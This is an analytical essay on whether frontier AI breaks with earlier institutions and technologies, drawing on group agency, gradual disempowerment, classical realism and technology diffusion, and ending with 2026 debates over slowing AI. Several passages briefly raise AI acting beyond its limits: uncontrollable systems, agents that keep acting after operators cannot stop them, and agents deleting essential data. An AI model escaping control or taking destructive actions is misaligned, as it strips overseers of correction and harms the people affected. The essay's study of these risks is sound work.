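In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) says an agent needs an internal state that represents how things are, another that represents how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on the first to achieve the second. A company can meet all three conditions, with sales forecasts, a profit target and staff who act on them. A crowd of pedestrians does not, and neither do workers on strike, because the individual strikers are still the ones acting. List thinks we should accept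 that companies really are agents because economists cannot make sense of their behaviour otherwise, which is the same sort of reason we have for believing in gravity. He also describes a company as an artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

A sceptic might say that a company's aims are just shorthand for the aims of its members. A small voting puzzle shows why this is too quick. Suppose a company's rules tell it to open a mine if the mine is safe, lawful and profitable. Three directors vote on each point. Each of them doubts exactly one point, and each doubts a different one:

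| | Safe? | Lawful? | Profitable? | Should it open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Company | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes |

The company is now committed to opening a mine that all its directors oppose. List uses formal results of this kind, some of which he developed with the philosopher Philip Pettit, to argue that a group can hold views that none of its members hold.

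### Whether such systems have goals

The two precedents therefore conflict. Farrell and colleagues think that people turn markets and states into characters because stories about characters are easy to follow, and they call chatbots the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit. List thinks that some organisations do have goals. Slee (2023), in *What Kind of Thing is Artificial Intelligence?*, takes a position in between: corporations act in their own interest, as ant colonies do, but he denies that either has values or a point of view the way a person does.

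The two sides conflict less over markets, because List's account does not make a market an agent. A market has no target of its own and no staff to pursue one. Companies and government departments are harder cases, because the two sides judge them by different standards. An AI agent that books flights plausibly meets List's three conditions, since it has a record of the available flights, an instruction to find a cheap one and a browser to book it with. It would fail the standard of Farrell and colleagues if it could not set itself a new goal or revise its picture of the world as a person does. But a company whose founders wrote its purpose into its charter might not meet that standard either.

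A model that answers a single question about deposits is therefore similar to a library or a price, but it becomes more like a company when a developer connects it to tools and gives it a task. Neither precedent covers every use of frontier AI, and adding a tool such as a browser can change which one fits.

### A company, a state and an AI agent compared

One can compare the three without settling what a goal is:

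| | Company | State | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Outlives its staff; ends by bankruptcy, merger or closure | Often lasts for centuries and through many governments | A task may last minutes or weeks; operators can store the model and restart it unchanged |
| Goals | Come from its charter, owners and managers; usually include profit | Come from laws, rulers and voters, who often disagree | Come from the user's instructions and from tendencies acquired in training |
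| Opacity | Courts can seize its files and question its staff | Similar, except where secrecy laws apply | Operators can log its actions, but can interpret its internal workings only in part |
| Speed | Days or months for a major decision | Often years for a law, hours in an emergency | Often seconds for a step, at any time of day |
| Copying | Needs new staff, premises and training | Others can copy a constitution quickly, but not a working civil service | Minutes, given the model and enough chips |
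| Legal liability | Can own property, sue and pay damages | Liable as far as its own law and treaties allow | Generally not a legal person; any liability falls on people or companies |
| Dependence on human cooperation | Needs staff, suppliers and customers | Needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers | Needs chips, power and usually a paying operator, but little cooperation with each action |

Some of these entries will date quickly. In April 2023 Slee wrote that AI had no memory of its experiences and no consistent character from one conversation to the next. Developers have since given many agents files for notes, so how long an agent persists is now partly a design choice.

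The row on liability matters most to anyone harmed by such a system. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, yet no individual bore legal responsibility in proportion to the disaster. List uses the case, which he takes from Pettit, to explain what philosophers call a responsibility gap. The obvious remedy is to hold the company itself responsible, since it has assets to lose and can change its procedures.

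An AI system could leave the same kind of gap if it caused serious harm even though its makers and operators had all been careful. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can make and act on moral judgements, or if their legal representatives take full responsibility for the systems' actions. He also wants the arrangement backed by insurance or other assets, because a program that owns nothing can't pay a fine. Where neither condition is realistic, he suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays even if nobody was at fault. These proposals extend company law and the law on dangerous products, so the precedent is useful here.

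But List, the philosopher who argues most carefully for the parallel between AI and companies, also thinks that some AI systems are a break with earlier technology. A company is made up of people and can act only when some of them do, whereas an AI system may run with little or no human input once people have designed and started it. He also calls the implications of machines that make high-stakes decisions in open environments "qualitatively novel".

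### The need for human work and consent

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier institutions have stayed roughly answerable to people because they depended on human cooperation. The paper explains how people could lose power even if AI progressed smoothly, a possibility Kulveit had written about in 2022.

People influence institutions openly, by voting, striking or refusing to buy. They also influence them by being needed, which is easy to overlook because it has been true in every known society. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for more than a century. Firms make what people want largely because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by doing work that firms need.

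Governments have needed people too. They extended schooling and political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be able to compete with people at nearly all cognitive work. A firm that kept people in charge of every decision would then lose business to firms that did not, and governments would face similar pressure from rival governments. Institutions could gradually lose their reasons to care about ordinary people even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked.

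Redistribution might not solve the problem. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen a comfortable income. Citizens now depend on the government for their income, and it no longer depends on their work for its revenue. If it stops listening to them, they have no work to withdraw and little tax to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, since people who have lost their economic influence must rely entirely on their political influence, which AI may also be weakening.

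Their best historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their people. Such states can often buy the loyalty of elites and soldiers and do less for everyone else. This suggests that governments serve people partly because they depend on them, but it does not show that dependence is the only reason. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it also still taxes its workers.

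Being needed has also not always given people much say. Runciman mentions the slaves who built the Egyptian pyramids and the migrant labourers who died building World Cup stadiums in Qatar. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that even a cruel system has to keep enough of its workers alive, and that AI could remove even that need. That answer is persuasive, but it supports a narrower claim than the one about accountability. Dependence limits how badly an institution can treat people as a group, while laws, habits and organised pressure account for much of any better treatment they receive.

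On this argument, AI could be different in kind even without a jump in any trend. Markets, states and companies have all depended on human work, and an institution that did not would have a new relationship with people. But this would follow only if AI could replace most human work, and if firms and governments let it.

### Resistance and conflict

People might also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios such as this one depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, such as companies using their profits to win weaker regulation, and leave out feedback that slows adoption, such as layoffs leading to strikes and then to new laws.

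Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely. Conflict might even begin before the technology is ready. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people's expectation of very advanced AI, whether or not it arrives.

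This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest mainly to explain how automated surveillance and policing could defeat it. The criticism is weaker when applied to the mechanism. The Luddites did not stop the machines, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios needed scripts and could not yet get them elsewhere, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that kind of leverage.

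Much therefore depends on timing. People who organise while employers and governments still need them could win lasting protections, such as a legal right to have a human official decide their case. If they wait until nobody needs their work, they would have to rely on the rights they already hold and on the goodwill of whoever controls the machines. Jedlička suggests that fear of AI may grow faster than AI itself advances. This is the most hopeful part of his argument because such fear could lead people to organise in time, although early conflict could also end in repression.

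### AI as a fourth actor

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose that lawmakers treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They argue that earlier technologies amplified the power of existing actors, whereas some AI systems now exercise power themselves. They think it is wrong to classify AI legally as a product, platform or infrastructure, because each label brings its own rules and the rules conflict. They want a constitutional remedy in which the four actors check one another, much as the branches of a government do.

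They say that this gives AI neither consciousness nor legal personhood. They use a practical test, under which something is an actor if others have to plan around what it does, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily get past it. They point out that courts came to treat companies as actors for similarly practical reasons, without first deciding whether a company has a soul. A fraud-detection system that freezes a customer's bank account passes the test, but a market fails because nobody can trace a particular decision back to it.

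The test seems too easy to pass. A traffic light would pass it, because drivers plan around the light, treat red as an instruction and cannot easily get past it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would exclude the traffic light by their further criteria, which include opacity and the ability to combine information from many sources. But credit-scoring software could meet most of those criteria long before frontier AI existed, so the proposal does not isolate what is new about the latest models.

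The proposal could also blur responsibility. The bank chose the fraud-detection system, set the level of suspicion at which it freezes an account, and can switch it off. A customer who can't pay her rent because her account is frozen needs someone at the bank to unfreeze it, and letting the bank blame a fourth actor would not help her. List warns against letting people escape blame because "the algorithm did it". The proposal makes more sense for an agent that keeps acting after its operator can no longer stop it.

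## Classical realism: new weapons and unchanged rivalry

A constitution can make people, companies and public bodies check one another because courts and police stand behind it. Nothing comparable stands behind an agreement between governments. Washington can fine a company that breaks American law, but it cannot take China before a judge with the power to enforce a ruling. Classical realists, who explain politics by lasting human drives and the struggle for power among groups, think this matters more than any invention. Their case for continuity rests on three premises:

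1. People seek security and power, and so do the groups they form.
2. No authority above states can protect them from one another.
3. New tools change the means of rivalry but not its causes.

If these premises are true, governments will compete over frontier AI as they competed over battleships and missiles, and diplomats can use the methods that worked before. The dispute about AI is mostly about the premise on new tools, which two leading realists abandoned when they considered nuclear weapons.

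### An old argument about fear and power

Accounts of the tradition usually start with Thucydides, the Athenian who wrote a history of his city's war with Sparta (431–404 BC). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations*, he blamed the war on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. He did not think the quarrels just before the war were its real cause.

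In 416 BC Athens invaded the small island of Melos, which had been no threat to it. The Athenian envoys told the islanders to leave justice out of the discussion, since it counts only between equals, and to choose between surrender and destruction. The Melians trusted in the gods and their Spartan allies, refused, and were destroyed. Thucydides may not have shared the envoys' view, although readers often assume he did. He goes on to describe how the Athenians attacked Sicily, overestimated their strength and eventually lost the war. In *What is Classical Realism?*, Lebow (2024) argues that great powers tend to be their own worst enemies, and he counts this among classical realism's main insights.

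Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian, explained in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932) why groups behave worse than their members. A person can give up an advantage for someone else's sake, but a nation hardly ever does, and it uses even its citizens' generosity for selfish ends, as when a soldier gives his life in a war of conquest. Likewise, an engineer at an AI company may want everyone to slow down and still spend her days helping her employer get ahead.

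Niebuhr influenced Hans Morgenthau, a German-born scholar who found refuge in the United States and turned these ideas into a theory. Morgenthau granted in *The Intellectual and Moral Dilemma of History* (1960) that people are masters at understanding and controlling nature. But his earlier *Scientific Man vs. Power Politics* (1946) attacked the hope that science could settle political conflict in the same way. He thought that the wish to dominate, unlike hunger and other needs, has no limit. Politics therefore calls for "the wisdom and moral strength of the statesman" (quoted in a Carnegie Council summary of his thought) rather than an engineer's reasoning. The same doubt applies to the hope that AI researchers could end the danger by making models obedient. If the United States and China both had perfectly obedient models, each would still worry about what the other might order its models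 to do.

Robert Gilpin, an American political scientist, restated the argument in the language of economics in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). A state tries to change the international order when it expects the benefits to exceed the costs. Power grows faster in some states than in others, so a rising state eventually finds a challenge worthwhile, while the leading state must spend more and more to defend its position. In the past, a great war usually settled the contest between them. Gilpin doubted that modern scholars knew much about the behaviour of states that Thucydides had not known. On his account, AI could change who rises, how fast, and what a challenge would cost, but governments would still weigh the expected benefits against the costs.

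### Human nature or the state system

Lebow refuses to count Gilpin as a classical realist and calls him "a fellow traveler of neorealism". Neorealism, a later theory associated mainly with Kenneth Waltz, explains what states do by the structure of the state system alone. In Waltz's version, human nature hardly matters. Even peaceful states must look after their own safety because nobody else will protect them, and the important facts are how many great powers there are and how strong each is. A neorealist can therefore drop the premise about human drives and keep the other two.

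Lebow believes he coined the name "classical realism" for the older school around 2000, although Stirk (2005), in *John H. Herz*, quotes a use of it from 1986. According to Lebow, classical realists care about things Waltz left out, such as leaders' misjudgements, justice, and the ties between domestic and foreign politics. They also think that rivals who share customs and some sense of community will compete within limits, and that without these a balance of power offers little safety. A classical realist studying competition over AI would therefore look at the leaders in Washington and Beijing and whether they trust each other's word, as well as how many chips each country has.

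John Herz, another refugee from Nazi Germany, doesn't fit neatly into either camp. He became famous for describing the "security dilemma", in which one state arms for its own safety, its neighbours arm too because they can't be sure of its intentions, and everyone ends up less safe. Stirk stresses that Herz attributed the dilemma to uncertainty rather than a universal wish to dominate, and that Herz himself used this point to distinguish his realism from Morgenthau's.

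The French thinker Raymond Aron criticized Morgenthau's theory as too general. To say that Napoleon, Stalin and Hitler all did no more than struggle for power, he wrote, is "incontestable, but not very instructive". The same problem limits the theory's use for AI, because we cannot use a theory that fits any foreign policy and any weapon, like the claim that everything is a network, to judge whether a particular weapon is new.

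Much academic writing on AI and world politics is open to this objection. In *AI Technologies and International Relations*, Bode (2024) reviewed the literature and found that most work in strategic studies adds AI to established ideas such as the balance of power. Some of these writers treat technology as a neutral tool that states use for their own ends, while others treat it as a force with its own logic, to which states can only adapt. Neither approach encourages researchers to examine what AI in particular does.

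### Morgenthau changes his mind about the bomb

Morgenthau at first treated nuclear weapons as the premise about new tools would suggest. Bousquet (2024), in *Nuclear existentialism*, writes that he supported the hydrogen bomb and intercontinental missiles in the 1950s, and in 1956 wanted the United States to be ready to fight a limited atomic war. Within a few years he had changed his mind, and held that no nuclear war would stay limited and that the bomb could only be an instrument of "suicide and genocide". The philosopher Karl Jaspers probably influenced him, since in early 1961 Morgenthau wrote a very admiring review of Jaspers's book on the atomic bomb.

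Later that year Morgenthau published "Death in the Nuclear Age", an essay about what gives a death meaning, in *Commentary*. People know they will die, he argues, and look for ways to make this bearable. Some believe in another life, though he thought modern secular societies had largely lost that comfort. Some choose what they die for, as a soldier may. Nearly everyone hopes that something will outlast them, if only a grandchild's memory. Nuclear war would take away the comforts that remain, because it would kill people who had chosen nothing, along with those who would have remembered them. In an extract in Arms Control Wonk's *From Here to Eternity* (2018), Morgenthau uses examples from the *Iliad*, in which Achilles avenges Patroclus and Priam mourns Hector. He thinks the deaths of Patroclus and Hector would have lost their meaning if everyone who could remember them had died at the same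 moment.

Morgenthau complained that people still saw nuclear death as "only a quantitative extension of the mass destruction of the past". He thought it differed in kind because it had transformed the meaning of human existence. But this holds only for war on an enormous scale. Hiroshima had survivors who mourned its dead, and Bousquet points out that humanity could conceivably destroy itself only after the hydrogen bomb and the large arsenals of the 1960s. One could also object that plagues and massacres had wiped out whole communities, and everyone who could remember them, long before 1945. Morgenthau's best reply would be that some people had always survived to write the history.

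In *The Four Paradoxes of Nuclear Strategy*, Morgenthau (1964) thought governments were facing a new age with the habits of an old one. They committed themselves to using force, but the fear of having to use it paralysed them. They looked for ways to fight a nuclear war without its predictable results. Some hoped for a "clean" hydrogen bomb, but Morgenthau pointed out that, according to an official American handbook, even a pure fusion bomb would leave some radioactivity. Governments also built more weapons while trying to stop the arms race. They kept up alliances that the bomb had made obsolete, since an ally could no longer be sure that Washington would risk New York to save Paris.

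A footnote to the same article complicates his case for a new age. Morgenthau quotes the historian Bernadotte Schmitt on Europe between 1872 and 1913, when governments spent all they could on their armies. By 1914 the relative strength of those armies was about the same as four decades earlier, and people felt less safe. An arms race could therefore be futile well before 1945, though the war that followed could not yet destroy everyone who took part.

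By 1958, as Lebow recounts, Morgenthau was calling for a form of political organisation above the nation-state, although he had once scorned internationalists. His view of human nature had not improved. He had always blamed the wish to survive for much of the conflict between states, and he now hoped that fear for their survival would push them into a common order.

### Herz and the hard shell

Herz reached a similar view by thinking about territory, first in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957) and then in *International Politics in the Atomic Age* (1959). He argued that a government could claim to rule an area because its armies and fortresses formed a "hard shell" around it, which an enemy had to break before reaching the people inside. Economic blockades, propaganda and bombers had already weakened the shell, and nuclear weapons bypassed it, so even the strongest state could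 no longer protect its territory. Herz concluded that the structure of international politics had changed and that the traditional concepts alone could no longer explain it.

In *The Territorial State Revisited* (1968), Herz took back part of this argument, though the journal's editors remarked that some readers might think he had been right the first time. He now saw signs that territory was regaining its importance. Dozens of former colonies had become states and held firmly to their borders, and nuclear weapons, though able to cross any border, had proved too dangerous to use for changing borders. Herz had been right about what missiles could do, but too quick to infer from that what would happen to states.

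Other realists drew the opposite lesson from nuclear weapons. Stirk cites Robert Jervis, who argues that they had much the same effect as a strong defence, and John Mearsheimer, who thinks the superpowers would probably have feared each other more without them. They reason that a state has little cause to attack if nobody can win. So realists could agree that the bomb was important and still disagree about whether it made states more or less secure.

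### A test for new weapons

The arguments of Morgenthau and Herz contain a test that we can apply to other inventions. A weapon is a break with earlier technology if using it can no longer serve any rational political end. The test comes from the advice of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, that nobody should start a war without first being clear about what he means to achieve by it. An essay in The New York Review of Books connects this advice with the American strategist Bernard Brodie, who saw almost no useful purpose in nuclear weapons except to prevent war.

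Suppose V is the value of what a government could win in a war, p is its chance of winning, and L is what it would lose by fighting. A purely calculating government would fight only if p × V is greater than L. Better rifles raise p or lower L, but governments still make the same calculation. In an all-out nuclear war L is greater than V, so even a government certain to win (p = 1) would lose more than it gained.

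The test is about using a weapon and is less informative about owning one. Governments have kept nuclear weapons for about eighty years because the threat of using them is useful. Still, great strength may be less useful than it used to be. Morgenthau later described the United States as "weakened by the very magnitude of its material power", and called this one of the paradoxes of the nuclear age.

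### Frontier AI under the same test

Most military uses of AI do not meet this standard for a break and are closer to the rifle or the radio than to the hydrogen bomb. A model that finds flaws in enemy software, sorts satellite pictures or plans supply routes makes force cheaper or more accurate, and so more useful for political ends. The same goes for a model that makes a country richer and lets it buy more weapons.

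Former American secretary of state Henry Kissinger, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and former senior Microsoft executive Craig Mundie made a related distinction in "War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", which *Foreign Affairs* published in November 2024, a year after Kissinger's death. They expect states to balance against one another in familiar ways as long as people make the decisions, but they expect a new kind of disorder if AI becomes an actor in its own right.

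An AI system that its builders could not control might meet the realists' test, because winning the race to build it could itself be the disaster. Imagine two states, A and B, that can each build such a system or hold back. All the figures here are invented. Being the only state with the system is worth 20 to its owner and costs the other state 20, and if both have it these effects cancel out. A disaster costs each state 100, and is likelier if both build in haste. The table shows the expected result for A:

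| Chance of disaster if one builds / if both build | Neither builds | Only A builds | Both build | Only B builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 20% | 0 | +10 | −20 | −30 |
| 25% / 40% | 0 | −5 | −40 | −45 |
| 25% / 50% | 0 | −5 | −50 | −45 |

With risks of 10% and 20%, A does better by building, whether or not B builds. B reasons the same way, so they enter the race that realists expect, in which both build and both end up worse off than if neither had.

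With risks of 25% and 40%, A would be worse off as the sole winner than if nobody built the system, so winning no longer serves any sensible aim. But A will build if it believes that B is building. Herz saw the same problem with nuclear war and warned that someone might start one even though it would be pointless. At these risks, inspectors who could assure each side that the other was holding back might be enough to stop the race. With risks of 25% and 50%, A should hold back even if B builds.

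Whether frontier AI passes the realists' test therefore depends on how likely a disaster is, but states will decide whether to race based on how likely their leaders think it is. If two governments disagree about the risk, one that thinks it is small will keep building even if the other is frightened.

### The argument over slowing down

In September 2026, company heads and presidents were arguing about this in public. On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate worldwide. Anthropic unilaterally committed only to the evaluators. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak (2026) reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised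 to match that commitment. It also reported that Elon Musk, whose company competes with both, wrote "Dario is right".

A realist would have expected Anthropic to make some promises on its own and others conditional on what its rivals do. Letting evaluators in does little to hurt a company's competitive position, but slowing down alone could make it fall behind.

The British historian E. H. Carr would have been more suspicious. He argued in 1939 that those who benefit from an existing order present it as good for everyone, so that peace becomes "a special vested interest of predominant powers". Anthropic and OpenAI are among the leaders, and could gain from a pace that kept them in the lead. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which has less of a lead to protect, implied that the industry did not need to slow down, as the Indian news service ETV Bharat (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed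 Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Musk's support fits Carr's view less well, unless he hoped to gain from his rivals' restraint. But if self-interest can explain both support and opposition this easily, Aron's objection applies again.

President Trump refused to slow AI development. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes his speech at the United Nations that month, in which he renamed AI "super intelligence" and said whoever wins it wins. Days later he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he vowed never to stifle AI, according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (Associated Press, 2026).

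Realism explains this refusal well. A leader who is sure that the rival will build has little reason to hold back unless he thinks the danger is very great. But classical realists would not necessarily approve. Trump's speech is closer to what the Athenians said at Melos than to what Thucydides thought of them. Morgenthau held that there could be no political morality without prudence, by which he meant considering the likely consequences. A prudent leader would ask what the winner of this race would actually possess.

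Trump also agreed to talk to China. After he met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, which The Express Tribune (2026) covered in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

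The talks do not count against realism. Morgenthau advised rivals to avoid moral crusades and look for compromises that served them both. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and kept building missiles. A channel for incidents likewise leaves both sides' positions intact. An agreement that left one state behind the other, and that both kept without enforcement, would be stronger evidence against the theory. By early October 2026 the two governments in the talks had announced no such agreement.

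Realism is less helpful in explaining the source of the alarm. The Spartans feared the Athenians, and Americans feared the Soviet Union, but the industry leaders whose warnings Sinha describes fear systems they are building themselves. OpenAI had paused some of its own training after incidents with its agents. Companies also play a larger part in the dispute than one would expect from a theory whose main actors are states, although a classical realist could treat them as part of domestic politics.

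Experience may change governments' minds faster than argument does. Stirk quotes Herz's wartime observation that the average Englishman had failed for twenty years to grasp what the aeroplane meant for his island, then learned it in a few days of bombardment in 1940. Governments might learn about AI the same way, but only if the first serious disaster left them able to act on the lesson.

### Where the argument stops

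Realists can explain why states race without knowing much about what they are racing to build. In 1944 a realist could have predicted that the Soviet Union would want whatever weapon the Americans were making, but would have needed physicists to explain blast and fallout before predicting that the weapon would one day make all-out war pointless. Realism's premises about fear and the absence of a world government are equally compatible with AI that is a modest improvement, like a better radio, and with AI that nobody can control.

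The argument also assumes that the actors are groups of people. People, as Morgenthau describes them, want to dominate, fear death and hope to be remembered, and threats work on them because they have cities and children to lose. An AI agent acting on its own account might have nothing equivalent. Its operators can store it and restart it unchanged, so a threat that would deter a general might have no effect on it. Sinha thinks talk of "rogue agency" is misleading, and agrees with Farrell and colleagues that a language model has no concept of truth. But if Sinha is right, threatening a model makes even less sense.

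Herz's realism would apply to AI actors better than Morgenthau's would. The security dilemma requires only actors who can do harm and whose next moves others cannot foresee, whether or not they lust for power. An opaque model with access to tools could fit that description. A government might then arm against a rival's AI system that even the rival did not fully understand. Its diplomats could still ask for assurances, but the rival's leaders could not honestly promise how the system would behave.

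## Slow adoption as a reason to expect continuity

A government whose companies are first to build a powerful model still has to get its hospitals, factories and offices to use it. With earlier technologies, that took decades. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the same of AI, as they argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

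"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" in an unusual sense that includes electricity and the internet, and it expects AI to change the world about as much as they did. It rejects the picture of AI as something like a separate species that will decide its own future, and argues that people can stay in control of AI without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. The essay partly describes current AI, partly predicts its future and partly advises how to treat it, so evidence for one part may give little support to the others.

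### Four stages at four speeds

Their argument is about diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, including the changes in work and organisation that make it useful. A review of their work in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, explains the idea with law firms. Building a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool en masse is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor split diffusion again, into early use by individuals and the slower adaptation of organisations and laws. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, use software as the example:

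| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Studies of how much it helps users | Making a capable model reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals who build simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning, and worries about safety |
| Adaptation | Software made to measure for each person or team | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms |

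Benchmark results are therefore evidence about the first stage only. Narayanan gives the example of the bar exam, which a model can pass without being able to do a lawyer's job, because that job does not consist of answering exam questions.

Development and adoption also slow each other down. Developers have already trained models on most of the text on the internet, so Narayanan expects models to learn more from practice, which requires people to use them. With self-driving cars, a similar process took more than two decades. Better software let the cars drive in harder conditions, where they gathered better data for the next version, but safety concerns limited each expansion.

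Unreliability is one obstacle to turning a good model into a useful product. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 keynote to the machine-learning conference ICML, Narayanan (2026) reported measurements of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Suppose an agent gets seven of an office's ten weekly reports right. If it gets the same seven right every week, the office can hand those over to it, but if the seven vary, somebody has to check all ten.

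### How factories waited for electricity

The best-known precedent is the electrification of American factories. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. The economic historian Paul David (1990) found that in 1899 only 3% of American homes, and 8% of those in towns, had electric lighting. Electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity that drove factory machinery. Both took roughly another two decades to reach 50%.

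Devine (1983) traced the shift from steam to electricity in factories. Steam still provided around 80% of the capacity for driving machinery at the turn of the century, but electricity had overtaken it by 1920. In 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, electric motors provided about 78% of that capacity.

Productivity gains came even later than the motors because of how factories were built. A steam factory had one huge engine, which turned shafts and belts throughout the building. All the belts moved at the same speed, and owners stacked the floors around the engine to keep the machines close to it. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and left the rest alone. This brought almost no measurable gain in productivity, according to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's work.

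The real gains came when each machine got its own small motor. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so architects could design light, single-storey buildings and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. Narayanan adds that owners had to train and hire workers differently, and that the adjustment took 40 years. A law firm that gives its staff a chatbot but otherwise works as before is at roughly the same stage as a factory owner who had only replaced the steam engine with an electric one.

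David himself warned, in a longer version of the paper (David, 1989), that the comparison between electricity and computers would have many limitations if taken very literally. One difference that matters for AI is that a capable model, unlike an electric motor, might help a company reorganise around it, for instance by rewriting old software or training staff. A company also doesn't need a new building to use a model. But many present-day obstacles are legal or political, and better advice doesn't remove them. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious.

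Today's modest use of AI may not mean that change will come slowly, because low use at the start of an S-shaped curve is poor evidence of how steep the middle will be. In the factory figures, motors took about fifteen years to reach somewhat less than 5% of capacity. At that pace they would have had under 15% by 1929, but they had 78%.

### Counting users and counting hours

People who think AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology often cite a chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, pointed out that the chart compares ChatGPT with services that had reasons to start slowly. A social network is little use until one's friends join, Spotify was at first invitation-only, and Netflix charged a subscription. The chart also stops after two months, before anyone could have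 reorganised their work. They added that ChatGPT then apparently took a year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. That last point is weaker now, because OpenAI's Sam Altman announced 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

Their stronger argument is that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new feature overnight, but many of them will ignore it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically, and use of the thinking models rose sharply. A change in the product was enough to overcome the habit that had kept most people from the better models.

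Hours of use are more informative than numbers of users. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan cites an estimate that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures fit a simple formula:

gain in productivity = share of work hours with AI × gain during those hours

Both ends of the range imply a gain of 25% during the hours people use AI (0.125 / 0.5 and 0.875 / 3.5). If twice as many people used AI, each for half as long, the share of adults using it would rise to 80% but productivity would not change. If the number of users stayed the same but their use rose to a fifth of all working time, productivity would be 5% higher.

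Counting companies has the same weakness as counting people, because a firm that uses AI for one small task counts the same as one that has rebuilt itself around it. In the ICML keynote, Narayanan said that this rebuilding had hardly begun, even in software engineering, where coding agents caught on early. By his account, many companies that rushed to hand business processes over to agents are now discovering the costs and legal risks, such as when an agent deletes essential data.

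### Why faster coding produces less than one might expect

Programmers took up AI sooner than most other workers, so software is the best place to look for the later stages. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk for Persuasion, Narayanan divided a software engineer's work into three layers of roughly equal size. The first is deciding what to build, the second is writing and fixing the code, and the third is delivering it, which includes testing it, fitting it into the customer's systems and taking responsibility for it if it fails. AI mostly speeds up writing and fixing the code.

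His division into thirds limits the gain. If AI makes coding s times as fast and changes nothing else, a project takes 2/3 + 1/(3s) of its former time. If coding becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 70% as long, and a team can finish about 43% more projects. Even if coding took no time, the team could finish only 50% more.

Most of that gain comes early. If coding becomes three times as fast, the team already finishes about 29% more projects, and further improvements in coding speed add less and less. Narayanan's division into thirds is rough, but the limit would be similar if coding were a somewhat larger or smaller share of the work.

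Faster work doesn't necessarily mean fewer workers, either. In the Persuasion interview, Narayanan said that AI already writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing, perhaps slightly more slowly than before. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because machines would do better within five years. The number of radiologists has since grown, although they use AI enthusiastically. Narayanan says this is partly because people order more of a service when it becomes quicker and cheaper.

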